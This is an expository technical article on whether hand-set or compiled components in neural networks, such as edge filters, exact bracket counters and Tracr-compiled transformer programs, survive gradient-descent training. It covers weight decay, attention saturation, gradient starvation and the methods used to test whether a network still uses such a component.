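# Hand-engineered components in neural networks: do they survive training?

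## What it means to build a computation into a network

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers. Ordinarily, engineers choose the layout and collect examples, and a training procedure then adjusts the numbers until the outputs are mostly right. But a person can also set some of the numbers by hand so that part of the network computes something known in advance, such as an edge detector, a counter, an adder, or even a short program. Such a part is an *imposed component*. Whether it survives later training is an empirical question, and "survive" can mean more than one thing.

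### Networks in brief

The numbers are the network's *weights*, and they sit in *layers*. Each layer takes in a list of values, multiplies and adds them according to its weights, and usually passes the sums through a simple nonlinear function such as the ReLU, which keeps positive values and replaces negative ones with zero. The values a layer produces on a given input are its *activations*. A *loss* is a single number that measures how wrong the network's outputs are on the training examples. *Gradient descent* works out, for each weight w, how the loss L would change if w moved a little, and then takes a small step of size η in the direction that lowers it:

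w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

Many training set-ups add *weight decay*, which also shrinks every weight slightly at each step. The update rule is the same for hand-set weights as for any others, so training changes a hand-set weight if the loss depends on it.

Most current language models are *transformers*. A transformer reads a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running vector for each position, the *residual stream*. *Attention* layers carry information between positions, giving each position a weighted mixture of what the others hold. Between them sit small ordinary networks, called MLPs, that work on one position at a time. Both kinds of layer add their output to the stream and leave what was there in place, so that Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of networks, can write the stream after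 layer ℓ as a plain sum:

h_ℓ = h_0 + Σ (Attn_k + MLP_k), for k = 1 to ℓ

Here h_0 encodes the input. Because each layer adds its output to the stream, any later layer can read the result of an imposed component that writes there, but it can also read the original input and work from that instead.

### One filter of nine numbers

A small example will serve throughout. Take an image as a grid of brightness values from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and this 3×3 filter:

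```
−1   0   1
−1   0   1
−1   0   1
```

The filter slides over the image, and at each position it multiplies each of the nine pixels beneath it by the corresponding weight and adds up the products. Where the two left columns are black and the right one is white, the sum is 3. The sum is 0 on a patch of uniform brightness and on a horizontal edge, because each row cancels out. So the filter responds to vertical edges. It is called the Prewitt operator and has been used in image processing since 1970. Vision networks contain many filters of this shape whose weights come from training, but a designer can also set the weights of one by hand.

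One reason to build a computation into a network is that training data may not be enough. *Informed Machine Learning* (von Rueden, Mayer and colleagues, 2019), a survey of methods that combine training data with prior knowledge, starts from cases where examples are too few, or where a model that learned from data alone might violate a law of physics or a safety rule. Another reason is that a built-in computation can be exact. The hand-written filter gives exactly zero on a flat patch, even at brightness levels absent from the training images, while a learned filter only has to come close on those images. The contrast is starker for an adder, since a procedure that adds correctly only on familiar numbers is not really addition. Interpretability research, which studies how networks arrive at their outputs, also needs networks whose workings are already known. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues,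 2023) presents a compiler from programs to transformer weights, built partly to supply that ground truth. A person can also verify the filter's nine numbers on paper, but not a million learned ones.

All these advantages apply to the filter as written, before training. A proof about its nine numbers holds for the trained network only if the filter still computes the same thing and the network's output depends on it.

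### Five ways to impose it

The simplest approach is to keep the filter outside the network, run it over every image beforehand, and supply the resulting edge map as input, alone or with the raw pixels. This is a *hand-made input feature*, long used in both commercial products and research. Training cannot change the filter, but it can set the weights applied to the edge map to any value, including zero. Including the raw pixels matters a great deal, because without them the network has only the edge map to work from.

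A designer can instead put the filter inside the network and *freeze* it, meaning that training does not update its weights. A frozen filter in the first layer is much like an input feature, but one deeper in the network is quite different because its inputs come from layers that are still learning. Gradients pass through the filter to those layers, so training can change its inputs until its fixed computation produces something useful for the task, even if those inputs no longer resemble an image.

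With a *hand-set start*, the nine weights begin at −1, 0 and 1 and are then trained like all the others. Von Rueden and colleagues describe an early example, the knowledge-based artificial neural networks of the 1990s. Their builders arranged a set of if–then rules in a hierarchy and turned each dependency into a link with a positive weight, or a negative one where the rule contained a "not". They then added hidden units that the rules did not mention, perturbed all the weights, and trained the network. Training can change every number in such a network, so the designer controls only where training begins.

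A fourth approach leaves the weights free but charges for departures. The survey gives the general form of the quantity that training then minimises:

λ_l Σ L(f(x_i), y_i) + λ_r R(f) + λ_k L_k(f(x_i), x_i)

The first term is the usual error on labelled examples and R is a general-purpose penalty on the function f, the regulariser. L_k measures how badly f violates the prior knowledge, and the three λs set the balance. Since L_k involves only inputs and outputs, it needs no labels. For the edge filter one might penalise the gap between the channel's output and the true Prewitt response on each image. Or one might tie the weights themselves to their original values w₀, with a penalty λ‖w − w₀‖². In that case training can settle only where the two pulls balance, which gives

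w − w₀ = −(1/2λ) · ∂L/∂w

with L now the loss on the task alone. A larger λ holds the filter closer to its original. It holds the filter exactly in place only if the task loss exerts no pull there to begin with. This is a *soft constraint*: training can still change everything, at a price, and if the designer drops the penalty halfway through, what remains is a hand-set start.

Finally, the filter can sit behind a *learned gate*. The network computes a number g between 0 and 1 from each input and produces

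output = g · e(x) + (1 − g) · r(x)

where e(x) is the edge map and r(x) comes from ordinary learned layers. In a language model the counterpart is often a call: the model generates a request to a calculator, a separate program runs it, and the answer goes back into the text. If the module is fixed, training cannot change what it computes. It can change when the call happens, which arguments go in, and what becomes of the answer. A flawless calculator that receives the wrong operands returns the right answer to the wrong sum.

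Copying a trained component from one network into another differs from all of these practices. The copied component can be frozen or left trainable, just as a hand-written one can, but nobody specified what it computes, so there is no specification to check it against. Results about copied components therefore apply to hand-written ones only with that caveat.

### Four things that can happen to it

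Suppose the network with the edge filter learns to read handwritten digits. If training goes as the designer hoped, the filter still responds to vertical edges, and the network uses that response to find upright strokes, such as the stem of a 4. The component is then *preserved and used*. It can still be so after some *drift*. If the middle row changes from −1, 0, 1 to −2, 0, 2, for example, the filter becomes the Sobel operator, another standard detector of vertical edges.

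The filter may also be *bypassed*, meaning that it still responds exactly as before but the next layer's weights on it have fallen to zero, perhaps because other filters came to do the same job better. Inspecting the filter's nine weights would not reveal this, because they are unchanged.

A *repurposed* component is harder to spot. For example, one of the scanners that produced the training images might leave a faint vertical scratch on every page, and most of the 7s might come from that scanner. The filter correctly detects the scratch, and the network uses the response as a sign that the digit is a 7. The computation is intact and the output depends on it, but the filter now serves as a scanner detector. The network will make errors on 7s without the scratch, and examining the filter would not reveal the problem.

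Training may instead change the nine weights completely, for example to nine equal values, which blur the image. The component then retains none of its vertical-edge response and counts as *overwritten*. The slot can still be very important to the network, since blurring may be what the task requires.

The possible outcomes depend on how the component is imposed. Training cannot overwrite an input feature, a frozen filter or a fixed module behind a gate, though it can bypass or repurpose any of them. Reporting that a frozen component "survived" therefore adds very little, because freezing guarantees that it stays unchanged. A hand-set initialization can lead to any of the four outcomes, as can a soft constraint when λ is small. Outcomes can also be mixed, as when a network depends on a filter for some images but not for others.

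### Four ways to find out, and what each misses

The check that takes the least computation is the *distance between weights*, the square root of the summed squared differences between the original and trained weights. This distance can be large even when the function hasn't changed, because networks contain symmetries, which are changes to the weights that leave the function as it was. Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025) catalogue them in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*. With a ReLU after the filter, doubling all nine weights and halving the next layer's weights on that channel gives the same output for every image. The doubled filter is √6 (about 2.45) from the original, and so is a filter with all nine weights set to zero, which detects nothing. A filter turned on its side, which responds to horizontal edges but not vertical ones, is √12 (about 3.46) away. A filter scaled up tenfold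 still detects vertical edges but is about 22 away.

Comparing directions instead of distances solves the scaling problem but leaves others. Reordering the filters within a layer does not change what the network computes, provided the next layer's weights are reordered to match, and 64 filters have 64! (about 10^89) possible orderings. *Model Merging* (2026) points out that two networks that learned the same function may therefore look far apart. In attention, any invertible matrix and its inverse can be multiplied into the two matrices that set the weights between positions without changing the result. Distance can also understate change, which is a worse problem for this report, because a filter that the network bypasses can still show a distance of zero.

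*Out-of-distribution tests* measure how a network behaves on inputs unlike its training data, such as digits in chalk on a blackboard, or longer numbers in the case of an adder. The reasoning is that a hand-written rule holds everywhere, so a network that relies on it should keep working where a learned approximation would fail. The results are suggestive but not conclusive, because the test treats the whole network as a black box. The network may fail even when the filter works correctly. For example, doubling an image's contrast correctly doubles the filter's response, but the later layers may not have received a value above 3 in training and may mishandle a 6. Success doesn't prove that the network uses the imposed component either, since training sometimes produces a general solution elsewhere in the network.

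A *probe* is a small model, often just a weighted sum, that someone trains to read a quantity out of the network's activations. If a probe can recover the positions of vertical edges from layer 5, that information is present in layer 5. Barez and colleagues stress that this does not show that the network uses the information, because activations can hold leftovers from earlier processing that no later layer reads. The review *Probing Classifiers* (2021) notes that a powerful probe may also infer features that the network itself never uses. The edge filter's response is a weighted sum of nine pixels, so a linear probe can recover it from the raw image before any filter has run. Success at layer 5 may therefore mean only that the pixel information reached that layer. Two useful precautions are training the same probe on a network that never contained the filter and subtracting the accuracy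 that the probe reaches on random labels. Both make it clearer what the probe has found, but neither shows that the network uses it.

For use one has to intervene. *Ablation* removes or disables the component and measures what happens to performance. In the survey's notation, with M a score computed from the output, the effect of a component S on input x is

M(f(x)) − M(f(x with S replaced))

where the replacement may be zero, the component's average activation, or its activation on some other input. These are different tests. If the later layers use the filter only as a constant offset, zeroing it does damage and substituting the average does none.

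If removing a component has a large effect, the output depends on that component, but a small effect is much harder to interpret. If training has produced a second vertical-edge filter beside the imposed one, removing either alone may barely affect the digit reader, while removing both ruins it. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) therefore treats a component's importance as relative to what else is missing, and looks for the parts that become important once a given set has been removed. In language models, researchers often see later parts appear to make up for a deletion, which they call self-repair. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) asks whether a component with a strong direct effect is irrelevant, or important but backed up, if the network fully compensates for its loss. The paper argues that this is less of a problem for roughly sorting components into important and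 unimportant, because repair is usually incomplete and a few components matter far more than the rest. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, dispute the word "repair". They argue that the compensating parts were pushing against the component all along, and that deleting it merely releases them. On either account, deleting a component the network bypasses can have the same measured effect as deleting one it uses but has a good backup for.

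Ablation also cannot distinguish a component in its intended role from a repurposed one. In the network that learned about the scanner's scratch, deleting the filter lowers accuracy on the 7s, just as it would if the filter had been detecting strokes. Inserting the filter's activations from one image while the network processes another can help distinguish the two cases, by showing whether the output changes as the intended role predicts. The filter is probably serving its intended role if edges from the stem of a 4 push the answer towards 4, but it has acquired a different role if any long vertical line pushes the answer towards 7.

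## What theory predicts gradient descent will do to an imposed component

The effect of training on an imposed component depends on the gradient that reaches its weights and on weight decay. In simple cases, one can work out both on paper. No single theorem covers the whole question, and each proved result applies to one kind of network, under assumptions that networks used in practice only partly meet.

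### Weight decay on an unused component

Suppose the next layer multiplies the edge filter's response z by a weight v. By the chain rule, the gradient on each of the nine filter weights contains v as a factor. As long as v is zero, no gradient reaches the filter, and plain gradient descent leaves it unchanged. But v itself receives a gradient proportional to z, so training could make v nonzero if using the filter's response would lower the loss. A ReLU unit also gets no gradient if its input is negative on every training example, as might happen with a hand-written detector for a case missing from the training data.

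Weight decay acts even where there is no gradient. Loshchilov and Hutter (2017), in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*, separated the decay from the gradient step, which gave the optimiser called AdamW. Every weight now shrinks by the same proportion at each step, whatever its gradient. Their original rule multiplies the weight by 1 − λ, where λ sets the strength of the decay. The PyTorch library also scales the decay by the step size η, as *Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling* (2026) notes, so in practice the factor is 1 − ηλ. For language models, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives 0.1 as the typical λ. With a step size of 3 × 10⁻⁴, an unused weight has this fraction of its value left after 100,000 steps:

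(1 − 0.00003)^100,000 ≈ e^−3 ≈ 0.05

Half of the weight is gone after about 23,000 steps. Most training runs lower the step size η as they go, which slows the decay. If η falls to zero along a cosine curve, its average is half the starting value, and about 22% of the weight remains at the end of training.

Decay that shrinks all of a component's weights by the same factor changes its size but not its direction. This is harmless for an edge detector, because a filter at 5% strength still detects vertical edges, and a later layer could in principle multiply its response by twenty. But it harms a component that needs one of its weights to equal a particular number.

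### Saturated attention

An attention layer gives every position a score, or logit, and converts the scores into shares that add up to 1. The conversion, called softmax, exponentiates each score and divides by the total. With two positions and a gap g between their scores, the lower-scoring position gets the share

p = 1 / (1 + e^g)

and p changes with g at the rate −p(1 − p). People who write attention patterns by hand usually want the layer to pick out one position cleanly, and they get this by making the gap large. At a gap of 20 the losing position receives about 2 × 10⁻⁹ of the attention, and the rate of change is just as small. Every gradient that would alter the choice carries that factor. Even if the loss rose by a full unit for each unit of p, plain gradient descent at the step size above would move the gap by less than a ten-millionth in 100,000 steps.

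A saturated attention pattern stays in place whether or not it is useful, so finding it intact after training is no evidence that the network needs it. Saturation also protects only the choice of position. The matrix that determines what gets copied from that position still receives a normal gradient, because the position's attention weight is almost 1, so training can completely replace the copied content while the attention pattern looks unchanged.

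Adam, on which AdamW builds, weakens this protection. It divides the average gradient on each weight by that gradient's typical size, so a tiny but steady gradient can still produce a nearly full-sized step. A small constant in the divisor, 10⁻⁸ in the version that Loshchilov and Hutter set out, limits this effect. With that constant, a steady gradient of 2 × 10⁻⁹ produces 2/(2 + 10), or about a sixth, of a full step. On real data the sign of the gradient usually fluctuates, which makes the average, and therefore the step, smaller.

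Decay also shrinks the gap, and does so faster than it shrinks a single weight, because each score is a product of two sets of weights (the queries and the keys). Halving both sets cuts the gap to a quarter. After 23,000 steps with no opposing gradient, a gap of 20 has shrunk to 5 and the losing position's share has risen to 0.7%. By then the gradient is no longer negligible. If the task depends on the pattern, the gradient can keep the gap at that smaller size; otherwise the decay continues.

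### An exact counter

One might expect a component that computes exactly the right answer to be safe, since there is nothing for training to correct. The counter is the best-studied case where this fails. A recurrent network reads a string one symbol at a time and carries a running value h forward. El-Naggar, Madhyastha and Weyde (2023), in *Theoretical Conditions and Empirical Failure of Bracket Counting on Long Sequences*, took the smallest such network, with a single linear cell:

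h_t = W·x_t + U·h_(t−1)

Here x_t encodes the current bracket, so W·x_t equals a number a for an opening bracket and b for a closing one, with any constant bias included in both. U is the fraction of the old value that carries over. The network counts correctly if h ends at zero for every string with equal numbers of the two brackets, in any order, and at a nonzero value for every other string.

They prove that this happens if and only if a/b = −1 and U = 1. Six short strings show that the conditions are necessary. A single bracket must not give zero, so neither a nor b is zero. The string "()" must give zero, so b = −Ua. The string "((" must not give zero, so U is not −1. Both "(())" and "()()" must give zero, and setting the two expressions equal gives b − a = U(b − a). Either U = 1, in which case b = −a, or a = b, which would require U = −1 and is therefore ruled out. The conditions are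 also sufficient because, by induction, they ensure that h always equals a × (number of opening brackets − number of closing brackets).

Now let a = 1 and b = −1 but U = 0.99. On "(())" the value runs 1, 1.99, 0.97, −0.04. In general, after n opening and then n closing brackets the final value is

h = −(1 − Uⁿ)² / (1 − U)

which for a small fault is roughly −n²(1 − U). On a hundred brackets of each kind it comes to about −40. In squared error, that is a million times the penalty for the same fault on the short string. A network trained on strings of four symbols therefore has very little pressure on it to get U exactly right.

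Training on long strings brings the opposite trouble. Near a minimum where the loss has curvature κ, each gradient step multiplies the remaining displacement by 1 − ηκ, so the steps overshoot by more and more once ηκ exceeds 2. If the loss is half the squared error and only U is free, the curvature at U = 1 works out to n⁴:

| Brackets of each kind (n) | Final h at U = 0.99 | Curvature at U = 1 | Largest stable step size |
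|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.04 | 16 | 0.125 |
| 4 | −0.16 | 256 | 0.008 |
| 10 | −0.91 | 10,000 | 0.0002 |
| 100 | −40 | 100,000,000 | 0.00000002 |

At a step size of 3 × 10⁻⁴, plain gradient descent can settle on U = 1 with nine brackets of each kind but not with ten. Adaptive optimisers such as Adam have a different limit, but the range of slopes is the same.

Weight decay will move even a counter that starts out perfect away from its solution. With λ = 0.1, "(())" as the only training string, and a and b held fixed, the decay pulling U down balances the gradient pushing it up at U ≈ 0.994. The error is then −0.03 on the training string, too small to notice in a loss curve, but about −35 on a hundred opening brackets followed by a hundred closing ones.

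The way the task is posed can also bias the weights. In one experiment, El-Naggar and colleagues had the network classify strings by whether opening brackets outnumbered closing ones, with a count of zero in the "no" class. The output passed through a sigmoid, a function that maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. On a balanced string, an exact counter without a bias term passes 0 to the sigmoid and gets 0.5, the least confident answer possible, although the correct answer is "no". Giving closing brackets slightly more weight pushes balanced strings below zero and lowers the loss. This explanation is an inference from the set-up, but it fits their measurements. In the yes-or-no task, the average ratio a/b of the trained networks was above −1, meaning that closing brackets weighed more, but it was not when the network had separate outputs for positive, zero and negative counts.

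The trained networks came closer to the two conditions as the training strings grew from two to four to eight symbols, but did not meet them. In the yes-or-no task without biases, every network classified the training strings perfectly, but average accuracy on fifty-symbol strings was 69%, 89% and 93% for the three training lengths.

El-Naggar, Ryzhikov and colleagues (2023), in *Formal and Empirical Studies of Counting Behaviour in ReLU RNNs*, prove that a single ReLU cell counts exactly if and only if a = −b, a is positive and U = 1. (Since the cell cannot go negative, surplus closing brackets leave it at zero.) They report that weights meeting these conditions do not lie at a minimum of the loss in the most common set-ups, and that none of their trained networks met them exactly. Someone who starts training from a hand-set exact counter under one of those losses should therefore expect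 the gradient to lead away from it. The ReLU can also hide errors in the count. With U = 0.99, it clips both −0.04 and −40 to zero, the correct answer for a balanced string. The error appears only on strings such as a hundred opening brackets followed by ninety-nine closing ones, where the cell returns zero instead of a positive count.

Larger recurrent cells have the same difficulty. In *Exploring the Long-Term Generalization of Counting Behavior in RNNs*, El-Naggar, Madhyastha and Weyde (2022) trained three types of cell on strings of up to 50 brackets and tested them on strings of 1,000. Of the thirty networks, 29 failed on every long string, and the other, a ReLU network, got 4% of them right. The LSTM, which has learned gates that control what its memory keeps, was the most accurate on average but still failed after about 917 symbols. Its forget gate has the same role as U. The gate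 is a sigmoid, which reaches 1 only in the limit of infinite input, so exact counting requires saturation, which the researchers found in only a few networks. A person can easily set a gate to be saturated, but gradient descent approaches saturation ever more slowly because the gradient shrinks as the gate gets closer to it.

### Functions that depend on every input

Transformers have a more general version of the counter's steep loss surface. Some functions change their output when almost any single input changes. The standard example is parity, which is 1 if a string of bits contains an even number of ones and −1 otherwise, so flipping any bit changes the output. The *average sensitivity* of a yes-or-no function is the number of single-bit flips that change its output, averaged over all inputs. It is n for parity on n bits and 1 for a function that returns the first bit. For majority, which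 reports whether more than half the bits are ones, it grows only like √n.

Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, prove that transformers computing highly sensitive functions occupy isolated points in the space of weights. The idea is roughly this. Attention gives each position a weighted average over the input, so one flipped bit among n typically shifts that average by something like 1/n. To turn this sliver into a full change of answer, the network needs a strong amplifier, and layer normalisation, which divides each vector by its own spread, supplies one when the spread is very small. But a small error in the weights usually disturbs that spread, and the amplification collapses. Write S(ρ, n) for the average squared change in the output when one moves the weights a distance ρ in a random direction. Then

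lim(ρ→0) liminf(n→∞) S(ρ, n) ≥ liminf(n→∞) (average sensitivity)/2n − ε

where ε shrinks exponentially as the network gets wider. If the outputs are exactly ±1, the factor of 2 drops out. For parity the bound then approaches 1, which is the error of a model that answers 0 every time.

How this applies to a built-in component depends on whether the disturbance or the string length is fixed first. For any fixed disturbance, however small, the parity network fails at some string length, but at any fixed length a small enough disturbance does no harm. Training can also find the solution at a fixed length, and Hahn and Rofin report 39 converged runs on strings of 25 bits. The theorem assumes a width more than twelve times the number of layers, which ordinary language models easily satisfy. Its other conditions are more restrictive, because it covers only a single output and only encoders, in which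 every position can attend to every other. Most language models restrict each position to what came before. The theorem also describes the shape of the loss surface, not the path that training takes across it.

The experiments follow the theory at short lengths. Hahn and Rofin trained transformers on strings of 4 to 30 bits, ten times per function and length. The measured sharpness rose steadily with length for parity and stayed orders of magnitude lower for the other functions. In the 25-bit runs, it jumped when the loss fell to zero. The network then went on computing parity while weight decay shrank its weights and the amplification in layer normalisation grew exponentially to compensate.

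A network can compute parity in steps, writing out the parity of the first bit, then of the first two, and so on. Each step depends only on the previous answer and the next bit, so sensitivity per step stays bounded, and sharpness remained low even at input lengths of around 300. A hand-written algorithm that works through its input in steps should therefore tolerate small weight changes much better than one that computes the same function in a single pass.

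### Competition from the rest of the network

So far the component has been on its own. In a real network it sits beside thousands of trainable units that may learn to do the same job. The usual loss for classification, cross-entropy, is log(1 + e^(−yŷ)) for a label y of ±1 and an output ŷ, and the size of its slope is

1 / (1 + e^(yŷ))

Under the logistic loss, each example's gradient for every weight in the network is multiplied by 1/(1 + e^(yŷ)), where y is the label (±1) and ŷ is the network's output. This factor is 0.5 when the output is 0, and about 0.00005 when the network is confidently right with yŷ = 10. If ordinary layers have fitted an example that well, an imposed module receives about ten thousand times less gradient from it than at the start. The later layers will then hardly learn to use the module's output, even if it is relevant to the task.

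This effect is called *gradient starvation*. The name comes from *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), in which the most frequent features in the data starve the rarer ones. In *Gradient Starvation* (2020), Pezeshki and colleagues proved that when the learning of two features is coupled, increasing the strength of the stronger one lowers the network's final response to the weaker one. The proof assumes two classes, cross-entropy with weight decay, weak coupling, and a network so wide that its output is approximately linear in its weights. Its "features" are directions in a matrix of gradients, and a hand-written module need not align with any of them, so the theorem applies to modules only by analogy.

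The experiments go beyond those assumptions. In one, the researchers coloured images of handwritten digits so that the colour agreed with the label 80 or 90% of the time in training but only 10% of the time in testing. Ordinary training reached 91.1% accuracy on the training images and 23.7% on the test images. The same network trained on grey images reached 73.0% in testing, so the shapes carried enough information to do much better. The researchers propose a remedy called spectral decoupling, which replaces weight decay with a penalty on large outputs. The penalty prevents the network from becoming so confident that the gradient disappears, and it raised test accuracy to 68.4%. The network still learned the colour, but it also learned the shapes. In a second experiment, on hair colour in photographs of celebrities, the same kind of penalty raised accuracy on blond men, who made up 0.85%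 of the training data, from 40% to 83%, but lowered average accuracy by three points. The researchers acknowledge that they tuned their settings for the digits on the test condition, so those figures are better evidence that the effect can be controlled than of how well the remedy would work in practice.

Under this mechanism, either learned or hand-written layers can starve the other of gradient, depending on which supplies a strong, readable signal first. If a hand-written module already solves the task at the first training step, and later layers are connected to read it, little error remains for anything else to learn from.

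### How far the weights move

In some networks, training barely changes the weights. In *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018) multiply a model's output by a factor α and prove that, if the initial output is zero, the weights move a distance of order 1/α over a fixed training time. When α is large, tiny changes in the weights are enough to fit the data, so the model behaves like its linear approximation around the starting point. They call this *lazy training*. Very wide networks with standard random initial weights also train this way.

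An imposed component in a lazy network would keep its weights almost unchanged, but there are two reasons not to count on this. First, the theorem assumes that the network's output starts at zero, and a component that already does something useful usually makes it nonzero unless the designer cancels its contribution. Second, lazy networks perform badly. Chizat and colleagues compared ordinary and lazy training of the same wide networks on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. Ordinary training scored 89.7% on one architecture and 91.0% on the other, while lazy training scored 61.7% and 56.7%. They conclude that networks that perform well are far from the lazy regime. Hand-set weights can therefore be expected to move in a network worth using.

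How an imposed component's weights move depends on the training data. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) analyses a network whose prediction is vᵀBx, where B is a feature layer and v is the output layer, or head. The gradient on B is built from the training inputs, so B keeps exactly its original response to any direction in input space that never occurs in them, while its response to the directions that do occur changes.

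Gradient descent can distort a correct feature when the head above it starts out wrong, because both layers move to reduce the error. Suppose the correct answer is x₁ + x₂ and the feature layer already computes it, but the head's weight starts at 0 and every training example has x₂ = 0. Training only the head brings its weight to 1, and the network is then right for every input. Training both layers together in very small steps ends with the head at 0.79 and the feature's weight on x₁ at 1.27. Their product is 1, so the network fits the training data perfectly. But the feature's weight on x₂ is still 1, so the network returns 0.79 instead of 1 for the input (0, 1).

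The theorem generalises this to many dimensions. It assumes two linear layers, squared error, infinitesimally small steps, features that are good from the outset, a head that starts random or at zero, and training data that leaves some directions uncovered. Under those conditions, the fine-tuned network's error on unfamiliar data stays above zero throughout training, so stopping early does not remove it. In tests with deep networks on ten shifted datasets, full fine-tuning averaged 59.3% accuracy on unfamiliar data and 85.1% on familiar data, while training the head alone averaged 66.2% and 82.9%. Training the head first and then the whole network did better than both, averaging 68.9% and 85.7%.

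Direct measurements of the features give the theory more qualified support. On one dataset of animal photographs, fine-tuning moved the features of familiar images by 0.0188 on average and those of unfamiliar images by 0.0167. The difference has the predicted sign, but the unfamiliar directions clearly also move in a deep network. Training the head first had a much larger effect, reducing the movements to 0.0011 and 0.0009, respectively. The gradient argument does not depend on where B came from, but the features in these experiments were learned, and nobody had specified what they should compute.

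### Testable predictions

If no later layer uses a component's output, weight decay should shrink the component's weights at the rate ηλ while preserving their proportions. Without decay, the weights should not change. A change in their proportions would mean that a gradient is reaching them, and so that some later layer responds to the component. Checking the proportions does not work for saturated attention patterns, which should survive about equally well whether or not the network uses them. Only an intervention such as ablation can distinguish those two cases.

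A component that starts at an exact solution should move away from it during training if weight decay is on or the loss has its minimum elsewhere. The damage should show on long inputs well before it shows in the training loss. Golden networks, which are small networks known to solve their task exactly, allow a direct test. The component should stay in place if there is no weight decay, the loss is lowest at the exact solution, and the step size is small enough for the curvature. Compiled algorithms allow a similar comparison. After equal random disturbances to the weights, a one-pass parity program should fail at shorter input lengths than a program that writes out its intermediate results.

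A module connected from the first step should also end up with more influence on the output than an identical module added after the other layers have fitted the data. A penalty on large outputs should narrow this gap. If the module's weights are trainable, they should drift less when they are kept frozen until the layers that use the module's output have been trained. If the weights drift just as far when those layers are well trained as when they are random, feature distortion is the wrong explanation for the drift.

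## Networks whose weights were written by hand or compiled from a program

Testing those predictions requires a network whose computation is known before training begins. A few research groups have built such networks, either by working out the weights by hand or by compiling them from a program.

InceptionV1, an image classifier from Google, contains neurons that respond to curves. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) used the weights to trace how the trained network builds these neurons from earlier ones that detect edges and lines. They then set the weights of an artificial network by hand, using the same core ideas. When they showed synthetic curves to both networks, the responses of the hand-written neurons approximated those of the trained ones across a range of radii and orientations.

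The match is good evidence that the researchers had understood the algorithm. It is weaker evidence that InceptionV1 could use the hand-written neurons, because two detectors that agree on clean, artificial curves may differ on photographs, and later layers may rely on those differences. The direct test is to replace the trained neurons with the hand-written ones and measure classification accuracy. Lindner and colleagues describe a similar substitution in a transformer that had learned modular addition (addition that wraps round, as on a clock face). Researchers replaced some of its components with their own idealised version and found that this could even improve performance. This shows that a trained network can use a hand-written part, but not what further training would do to that part, because the researchers made the replacement after training.

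### Compiling a program that counts

Setting weights by hand is slow. RASP, a small programming language that Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav published in 2021, has operations that correspond to the parts of a transformer, and Tracr translates a slightly restricted version of it into weights. One of its example programs has three lines:

```
is_x       = (tokens == "x")
prevs      = select(indices, indices, <=)
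frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
```

At each position in a string, the program computes the fraction of tokens so far that are "x". For "xacx", it outputs 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2.

Tracr begins by turning the program into a graph of operations and working out which values each variable could take, so it needs to know the vocabulary and the maximum length in advance. It then translates each operation separately, assigns the pieces to layers in an order that respects their dependencies, and gives every variable its own dimensions of the residual stream. For this program the stream has 14 dimensions. Twelve of them encode the input, and the other two hold is_x and frac_prevs. Here are some of them after the network has processed "xacx", with a start marker in front:

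| Dimension | start | x | a | c | x | What writes it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| tokens:x | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | input embedding |
| tokens:a | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | input embedding |
| indices:1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | input embedding |
| one | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | input embedding |
| is_x | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | first MLP |
| frac_prevs | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 | second attention layer |

The line that defines is_x operates on each position separately, so it becomes an MLP. This MLP is a lookup table that sets is_x to 1 wherever the token is an x.

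The select operation produces a grid with a yes or no for every pair of positions. Here the answer is yes if the position to read from is the current one or an earlier one. Since every index has its own dimension, Tracr can write the grid directly into the matrix that determines the attention scores, using 1 for yes and 0 for no, and then multiply the values by 100. After the softmax, the selected positions share the attention equally, and a rejected position receives about e^−100, or 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴, times as much as a selected one. Because attention shares must add up to 1, a head always has to attend to something, so Tracr gives the start marker an intermediate score. The marker then receives the attention only when the program has selected no other position.

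Finally, aggregate becomes the averaging that attention already does. At the c, the head averages the is_x values 1, 0 and 0 and writes 1/3 into frac_prevs. The first attention layer and the last MLP do nothing and are present only because the architecture alternates attention and MLP layers, starting with attention.

To get a whole number instead of a fraction, Tracr uses the start marker again. If a head splits its attention equally among the marker and w copies of x, the marker's share is s = 1/(1 + w), and the next MLP recovers the count as w = 1/s − 1. In "xacx", the share is 1/3 and the count is 2.

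A score gap of 100 saturates these attention patterns, which largely protects them from gradients but not from weight decay. At the decay rate from the earlier examples, and with no opposing gradient, the gap would shrink to 5 in about 50,000 steps. The lookup table in the MLP is not protected from either gradients or weight decay.

### How compiled weights differ from trained ones

Lindner and colleagues acknowledge that these networks are artificial. Tracr assembles layers from hand-coded matrices, which they call unrealistic and inefficient. It reserves a subspace for each variable in every layer, even if the program uses that variable only once, whereas trained networks probably reuse dimensions. Its features line up with the axes of the residual stream, so anyone can read a variable such as is_x from a single number. RASP allows only all-or-nothing attention patterns and cannot express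 probabilistic computation, such as making one next word somewhat more likely than another, which is much of what circuits in language models do. Tracr also leaves out layer normalisation. For these reasons, Lindner and colleagues treat success on a compiled network as a minimum requirement for an interpretability tool.

In *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, Thurnherr and Riesen (2024) trained a model to translate Tracr weights back into RASP, using about 533,000 randomly generated programs. On 1,000 new programs, 73% of its translations behaved the same way as the original. Running such a decompiler before and after training might show whether a program had survived. But Thurnherr and Riesen warn that compiled weights are very sparse, while gradient descent produces dense and unstructured ones, and their decompiler learned only from the sparse kind.

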